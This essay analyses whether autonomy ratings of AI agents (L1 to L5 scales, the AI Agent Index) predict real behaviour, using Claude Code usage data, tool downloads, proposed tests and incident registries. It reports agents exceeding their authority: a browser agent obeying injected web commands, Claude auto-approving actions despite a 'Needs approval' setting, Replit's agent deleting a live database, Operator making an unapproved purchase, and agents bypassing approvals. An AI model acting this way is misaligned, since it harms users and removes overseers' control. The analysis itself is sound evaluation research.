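People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

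The explanation is plausible, but the heaviest users may have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day or more. Some of the rise in automatic approval could come from less trusting people using the product less, even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

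Users also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. Most sessions probably contain no interruption. If each session had four turns, and each turn had an independent 9% chance of an interruption, users would interrupt about 31% of sessions.

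The agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking a question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, however, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

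The two studies may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to a special question tool, and a count of such calls would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary answer. Their users are also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Until someone applies one definition to both datasets, it is unclear whether the agent or the user stops the work more often.

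Users also object after a turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues estimate that users correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure in about 46% of prompts. Two people independently labelled 90 prompts for whether the user was pushing back, and they agreed on 94% of them (kappa 0.89). But the language model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels on only 79% of a test set, so the estimate is less reliable than the human agreement suggests.

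### Claude's scores for individual tool calls

Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no bad consequences, and 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Claude then grouped similar calls, and the researchers averaged the scores for each group.

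| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Showing patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The levels in between have no descriptions. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment so that the scores could reflect considerations the researchers had not anticipated, and it considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than for interpreting individually. An 8.0 therefore doesn't correspond to a level on another scale. The health checks score near the top because nobody directs them, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale could put them at A.1, as a single automated task. An average can also hide variation, since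 a group averaging 5 might contain only calls scored near 5 or equal numbers of 2s and 8s.

Claude also classified 73% of calls as having a human in the loop and 80% as having at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. It classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex work (67% of calls) than on the simplest tasks (87%).

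A manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. The share of calls with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%. Anthropic's post gives no agreement figure for this check or for the autonomy scores, and refers readers to an appendix for details of the method. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether one person might score a call at 4 and another score the same call at 7.

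Other errors can make an agent look more autonomous than it is. For example, a customer's staff might review its work later, in a system Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest calls also appear to be security tests, and the researchers cannot tell whether the trades really happen. Because they sampled calls and not agents, an agent that makes 500 calls has 500 times as much weight as one that makes a single call.

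Only the developer has data on this scale, but it also has an interest in the result. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That conclusion would suit a company that sells agents, though it may still be right. The interruption rates support the claim that people keep watching, but they don't show how many mistakes people miss. Using Claude to judge Claude also risks repeating the agent's misunderstandings in the ratings. Anthropic discloses most of these limits, and outside raters could test the method on conversations that users agreed to share.

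### Who makes the decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures control more directly. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to Claude or the user, and classed it as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it).

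On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but about 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. That average was about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Prompts from users with more expertise in the task also led to more actions, with about five per prompt in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. But experts and novices do different work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions per prompt. Together the steps added about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

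The shares of decisions depend on what the classifier counts as one decision. Claude's share of execution decisions is higher if the classifier counts each edited file separately than if it counts the whole edit as one decision. Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records and found that over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. This supports the labels for type of work but provides little evidence about who made the decisions.

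Anthropic also warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. The public data give this some support. When two people rated the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100, Baumann and colleagues measured agreement of only 0.50 on a coefficient for numerical ratings, where 1 means identical scores. But if people struggle to agree, that is also a reason to doubt a model's answer, so human checks are still needed.

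### Which tools people install

The largest study of action scope is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents. The tools work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and come from 19,388 servers, which are small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. The data run from November 2024 to February 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. The model also classified each server as narrow (such as one that works with a single service) or general (such as one that controls a web browser).

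Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning label samples without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's on 81% of tools when sorting them into the three types, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. When they labelled tools as narrow or general, agreement was 72% and kappa only 0.3. The paper presents both the percentages and the kappas as agreement with the model, but a caption describes kappa as agreement among the human validators, so the two may measure different things.

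Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and general-purpose tools from 41% to 50%. Occasional labelling errors are unlikely to explain the rise in action tools, because it is so large. The rise in general-purpose tools is less certain, because it is smaller and people had more trouble telling these tools from others.

Downloads are also only an indirect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each download adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads files. The figures leave out many ready-made connections in chat products, and may mostly reflect developers trying things out.

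In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, tools that users had added through MCP made up 1.4% of about two million tool calls. More than 45% were shell commands, which coding agents can run without any added tools. A rater who counted a product's available connections would learn little about what these agents did. Knowing which tool an agent called isn't enough to tell what it did either, since a shell command can list a folder or delete it.

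The downloads can't test an action-scope rating for any particular product, because they don't show which agent used the tools. They can't test autonomy ratings at all because, as Stein points out, autonomy depends on how a system is configured.

### One product at several levels

The Claude Code records fit several of Feng and colleagues' levels. The matches in the table are approximate because nobody used their rubric to classify these sessions.

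| Record of use | Closest level |
|---|---|
| In 25% of the publicly shared sessions (all agents), people wrote all the code they kept | L1, operator |
| Users make about 70% of planning decisions | L2, collaborator |
| 35% of the agent's own stops offer a choice between approaches | L3, consultant |
| 12% of its stops request credentials or access, and 11% ask for approval | L4, approver |
| 20% to over 40% of sessions use full automatic approval | L4 or higher |

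These percentages can't be combined into a distribution of levels, because some are percentages of sessions, some of decisions and some of stops. One session can also appear in several rows, for example if a user chooses the plan, turns on automatic approval and then answers a question about which database to use.

The last row falls between L4 and L5, because the user no longer approves actions but can still redirect the agent. Automatic approval makes Claude Code more autonomous, but the rise in interruptions suggests that many of its users do more than observe.

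The AI Agent Index rates Claude Code L1 to L4. The records are compatible with that rating, but they support it only weakly because almost any pattern of use would fit so wide a range. Cautious use in the logs also wouldn't disprove a rating of what the design permits. A product that offers full automatic approval still permits it even if every customer keeps manual approval on.

Exercised autonomy can also change while the product stays the same. Suppose new users approve everything automatically in 20% of their sessions and experienced users in 40%, and each group accounts for half the sessions. The overall share is 30%. If the number of sessions by new users triples, the share drops to 25%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The product can also change, as it did after Anthropic collected its approval figures. Manual approval was the default then, but auto mode replaced it for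 many new sessions in August 2026.

Even the autonomy an agent is permitted can be hard to determine from its settings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested the permission settings of five commercial agents and found that the settings could make users appear to have control while reducing the control they had. The Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval", but the study describes cases of automatic approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's remote browser.

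Logs have a related weakness. They can record that a user clicked "approve" but not whether the user understood the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, concludes from earlier research that asking users for approval doesn't ensure they understand what they are approving. Two products with the same approval rate could therefore give people different amounts of control.

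### What a fair test would need

Records from one product can't establish predictive validity, because that requires several products with different ratings. Other developers' published data mostly cover different questions. According to Stein, the usage study of Perplexity's Comet browser reports what kinds of work people use it for and which websites it visits most. Neither shows whether users approve its actions, so the study can't be used to test Comet's rating of L4 to L5.

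Outside researchers studying coding agents could begin with public logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of the SWE-chat data with another collection, totaling 20,574 sessions from several agents. SyFI, a public collection hosted by the University of Washington, contains 357,161 steps by Claude and Codex and measures response time the same way for both. Response time includes time spent waiting for tools, so researchers would need to separate waiting from work.

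Claude Code and Codex would make a good first comparison because the AI Agent Index rates Claude Code as high as L4 and Codex only as high as L3. If that difference matters in use, Codex should ask users about plans and preferences more often on similar tasks. Researchers would need to match users' experience and task difficulty, since both affect how much freedom people give Claude Code.

A broader test would need developers to report the same information for a fixed version of each product:

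- the share of sessions under each permission setting, including the default
- how often the agent asks for approval, information or a choice, and how users respond
- how often users interrupt, take over or undo the agent's work
- which actions the agent takes, and whether anyone can reverse them
- runs that start from a script, a schedule or an event, with no user present

Non-interactive runs may be the most autonomous. Anthropic left them out of its study of 400,000 sessions, although it calls them a substantial share of activity. An enterprise agent that starts when an email arrives may have no user prompt from which to measure a turn. A better measure might be how many consequential actions it completes before a person sees any of them.

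Coders should assign the ratings without seeing the logs, and other people should code a sample of the logs without knowing the ratings. The test also needs enough products to make a match by chance unlikely. Assuming no ties, ratings unrelated to use would still put three products in the right order one time in six, but five products only one time in 120.

Even customers may be unable to get some of the necessary records. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a limit. For those products, the developer would have to supply the data or let an independent group analyse it.

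## Ratings compared with tests and incidents

No study seems to have compared published agency scores for several products with measurements of how those products behave. Such a comparison would directly test whether the scores predict behaviour.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) comes closest to comparing ratings with tests or incidents. It scores six systems, including Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT and Siri, on seven dimensions, and explains why each score is not one level higher. Most of the scores are based on documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026, and are provisional until someone observes the systems over a longer period. Testing whether provisional scores predict observed ones would require both scores for the same system.

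The experiment in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) sets an agent's level by writing the L1 to L5 roles into its instructions, rather than rating an existing product. At L4, the agent may involve the user only in risky or pre-specified situations. The experiment varies the level at one tier of a supply chain at a time and keeps the other tiers at L3. This can show whether changing the instructions changes agents' behavior. But it doesn't test how well raters infer a level from a help page, which is where a catalogue is most likely to go wrong.

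### The least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation in which an agent gets more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needed to reach that rate determines its level. A standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, logs the help, and the tester matches this log to the level descriptions.

To save rounds, the tester can start at the level they expect, then give less help if the agent passes and more if it fails. For an L1 agent, a correct first guess cuts the test from five rounds to two, because the tester only needs to see it pass at L1 and fail at L2. This shortcut assumes that more help never hurts, but Feng and colleagues point out that users can introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to follow. If an agent would pass alone but fails at L4 because a confused user rejects its correct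 steps, a tester who started at L4 would move down to L3 and never try L5.

The test also measures the help an agent needs, which may differ from the help it requests. An agent might ask which of two report formats the user prefers, wait a minute and then choose one itself. It could pass the round without a user and get L5, even though it consults the user every time in ordinary use. An agent that waits indefinitely for the same answer would fail that round. Nobody seems to have published results from an assisted evaluation, so it is unclear how often such cases would arise.

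### The most complex task an agent can finish

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure autonomy by the difficulty of the work an agent can finish alone. Their definition is

Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

where SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is a chosen threshold. If H is 80%, an agent that succeeds on at least 80% of six-step tasks, but on fewer of any longer ones, has an autonomy of 6.

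Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues count the steps by dividing the record of an agent's work into a hierarchy. Individual clicks form small steps, such as switching between colour themes, and small steps form larger ones, such as editing the layout and theme. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. They prefer this measure to the time a person would take, which depends partly on the person's ability, and to the number of clicks, which depends on how the agent operates the computer.

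Researchers asked a language model whether tasks at one level were more complex than tasks at the level below. The model agreed in 82.6% of comparisons, so the order was doubtful in about one case in six. The step count leaves out how steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes, so six routine steps count as more complex than a two-step negotiation. The steps also come from the agent's own attempt, so an agent that gives up early may leave a short record, and its failure could then be counted as a failure on a simple task.

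Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied the measure to existing records from 43 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Even in software engineering, agents' success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex. They could compare agents fairly on only a few coding benchmarks, because most benchmarks had tested different combinations of models and software. Their results therefore can't show whether the commercial products in a catalogue are ranked correctly.

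### Two agents ranked in opposite orders

Suppose two office agents attempt the same tasks, which have two, four or eight steps, and the threshold is 80% on both measures.

| Help from the user | Agent | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| None | B | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Approvals and passwords | A | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| Approvals and passwords | B | 92% | 90% | 85% |
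| Advice and preferences as well | A | 96% | 92% | 84% |

Agent A is more autonomous on the complexity measure. Without help, it reaches 80% on four-step tasks, while Agent B reaches 80% only on two-step tasks. But B is more autonomous in the assisted evaluation. B is rated L4 because it passes all the tasks once the user supplies approvals and passwords. A is rated L3 because it also needs advice on the longest tasks. This could happen if B fails mostly at login pages, while A misunderstands what the user wants from a long task.

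A is the better choice for a company that wants to run four-step jobs overnight, and B is better for someone who has eight-step jobs and doesn't mind typing a password.

The ranking can also depend on the threshold. At 70%, B passes everything without help, so its autonomy is 8 and its level is L5. A stays at 4 and L3, so B now ranks first on both measures.

Both measures combine competence with independence. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns agents for molecular science, proposes reporting them separately. One figure is the share of attempts in which the agent completes its cycle of work. The other is the mandatory human-intervention rate,

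R = N(gate) / N(decision)

which is the number of points where the agent must stop for a person, divided by the number of consequential decisions. If two L4 agents each make 40 such decisions, and one must stop twice and the other 20 times, their rates are 5% and 50%.

Testers also have to decide which of an agent's questions count as needing help. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a language model scores finished runs from 1 (did not complete) to 5 (autonomous completion). Asking for essential information that the agent could not have known doesn't lower the score. A booking agent that has to ask for the travel dates could get a 5, but it would probably fail the first round of an assisted evaluation, in which nobody answers.

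### Comet's rating and its conduct

Staufer and colleagues rated the autonomy of Perplexity's Comet browser L4 to L5, the highest range in their catalogue. They found no published safety evaluation, outside test or benchmark result for Comet itself. Public evidence about how Comet behaves comes mainly from disputes over web access and from security research, and much of it has little to do with its autonomy level.

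Perplexity argues that its assistants fetch pages as a human assistant would, which could be true at any level from L1 to L5. The undeclared crawlers that Cloudflare reported aren't evidence about Comet's rating either, because they collect pages for a company, whereas Comet is a browser agent that acts for one user.

Staufer and colleagues cite two security reports from 2025 about Comet itself. Brave, which makes a competing browser, described how Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The security firm LayerX described an attack that used a link to extract data from services connected to the browser. Both reports cover weaknesses that researchers found and do not show that criminals used them.

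Such an attack is likely to do more damage when the agent has a high autonomy level, because the agent may act on the hidden command before the user sees it. The level is less useful for predicting whether the weakness exists. For example, Staufer and colleagues report similar vulnerabilities in Opera Neon, another browser agent, which the AI Agent Index's online entry puts only at L3.

Comet's autonomy during the attacks also depends on the definition used. The user isn't involved, so Comet could still be L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But the attacker is directing it, so it has less autonomy under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, which requires freedom from external direction.

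### Incidents in the catalogue

One field in the catalogue lists known incidents and reported vulnerabilities. Eight of the 30 products have an entry there, made up of 2 of the 5 browser agents (40%) and 6 of the other 25 products (24%). Browser agents have the higher rate, as one would expect if more autonomous products caused more trouble. Staufer and colleagues write that documented security incidents "concentrate in browser agents", although most of the products with an entry are not browser agents.

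The numbers are too small to support a conclusion. The 95% confidence intervals for the shares are about 5% to 85% for the browser agents and 9% to 45% for the other products. If the eight entries had been distributed at random among the products, browser agents would have had two or more of them about 40% of the time. If browser agents had one fewer entry, their share would have been 20%, below that of the other products.

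Product type is also a poor substitute for autonomy level, since the group of other products includes HubSpot's Breeze, which can reach L5.

The entries also differ in kind. Comet's entries are about vulnerabilities, while Claude Code's is about an espionage campaign in which people misused the product. A simple count gives the same weight to a weakness found by researchers as to an actual attack, and to a product with one problem as to a product with ten.

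Researchers examine some products more closely than others. Eighteen of the 30 products have a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, and these may receive more reports than equally vulnerable products without one. Researchers who want attention also have more reason to test famous products. An empty field can therefore mean either that a product is safe or that nobody has examined it.

A fair comparison would also need to account for how much each agent is used. Suppose a popular agent completes 10 million tasks with five reported incidents, and a little-known agent completes 100,000 with one. The popular agent has more incidents, but its rate is 20 times lower. The catalogue records how often people search for each product (Claude Code peaked at 348,625 searches in a month), but not how many tasks the product performs.

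### Larger collections of incidents

More cases would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for unequal scrutiny. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of attacks, failures and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents, and labels each by the highest level of autonomy in the event. In the 336 records where a generative AI system itself acted, the share with real harm rises steeply with autonomy.

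| Autonomy in the event | Records | Share with real harm | Harm in field events | Harm in reported or demonstrated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The last two columns explain most of the rise. Nearly all the records about assistants come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness, and these records seldom involve a victim. More than half the records about fully autonomous systems are attacks or failures in the field, and most of those caused harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the shares for all 487 records as if every autonomy group had the same mix of sources, the results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

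Even a steady rise would not have shown that product ratings predict harm, because the labels describe events and the person who assigned them could see what had happened. Testing prediction would require a score given to the product before the event. A second person reviewed the labels but did not code the records independently, so there is no agreement figure. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

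Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, coded 695 incidents from two public databases. They labelled 453 as low autonomy, where the user was involved in each contribution the agent made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. Two people independently coded 139 incidents, with a kappa of 0.95 for autonomy. Agreement was much higher than for AutoGen applications or research agents, probably because there were only two levels and each report described a particular event.

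All 12 types of failure that Wang, Zhu and colleagues identified occurred at both low and high autonomy. Boundary violations, in which the agent does more than the user thought they had delegated, occurred in 170 low-autonomy incidents and 91 high-autonomy ones, about 38% of each group. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from these counts, because the databases contain only failures that became public. They do find that the failures take different forms at the two levels. In one low-autonomy incident, an image generator lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. In a high-autonomy one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

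### Agents that exceed their authority

Feng and colleagues give Operator as their example of L2, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. But in the egg purchase, the user had less control than an L4 approver would have had. The journalist would not have expected this from a correct description of the product's usual design.

In 2026, developers, government bodies and independent investigators reported further cases of agents acting outside their authorised scope. *Deviant Machines* (2026) examines 18 incidents documented between February and September, but people had to notice and disclose each one, so the count is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen.

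A rating of permitted actions could not have included these acts, because they were not permitted. It could still have given some warning if the coder had recorded how each limit was enforced. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. It had been instructed to change nothing, but it had the access needed to delete the database. A coder would have listed deletion only if they based action scope on the agent's access rather than its instructions.

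One defence of the ratings is that they describe an agent's design, not whether the agent complies with it. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how developers design an agent to operate, and the SAE driving levels likewise depend on the manufacturer's intent. On this view, an L4 agent that skips a required approval is faulty, but the coder who rated it L4 made no mistake. That is a fair defence of the coder, but a buyer who reads "L4" learns only that the agent should stop for approval, and needs other evidence that it will.

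Feng and colleagues allow for this in their proposal for autonomy certificates. A developer would have to submit evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher, and the certifying body would then run private tests, which could include an assisted evaluation. If a task includes a step that requires approval, an L4 agent should get stuck when no user is present, so an agent that finishes the task has bypassed the approval.

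Rare violations would be hard to catch by testing. If an agent bypasses an approval in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of revealing it. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.
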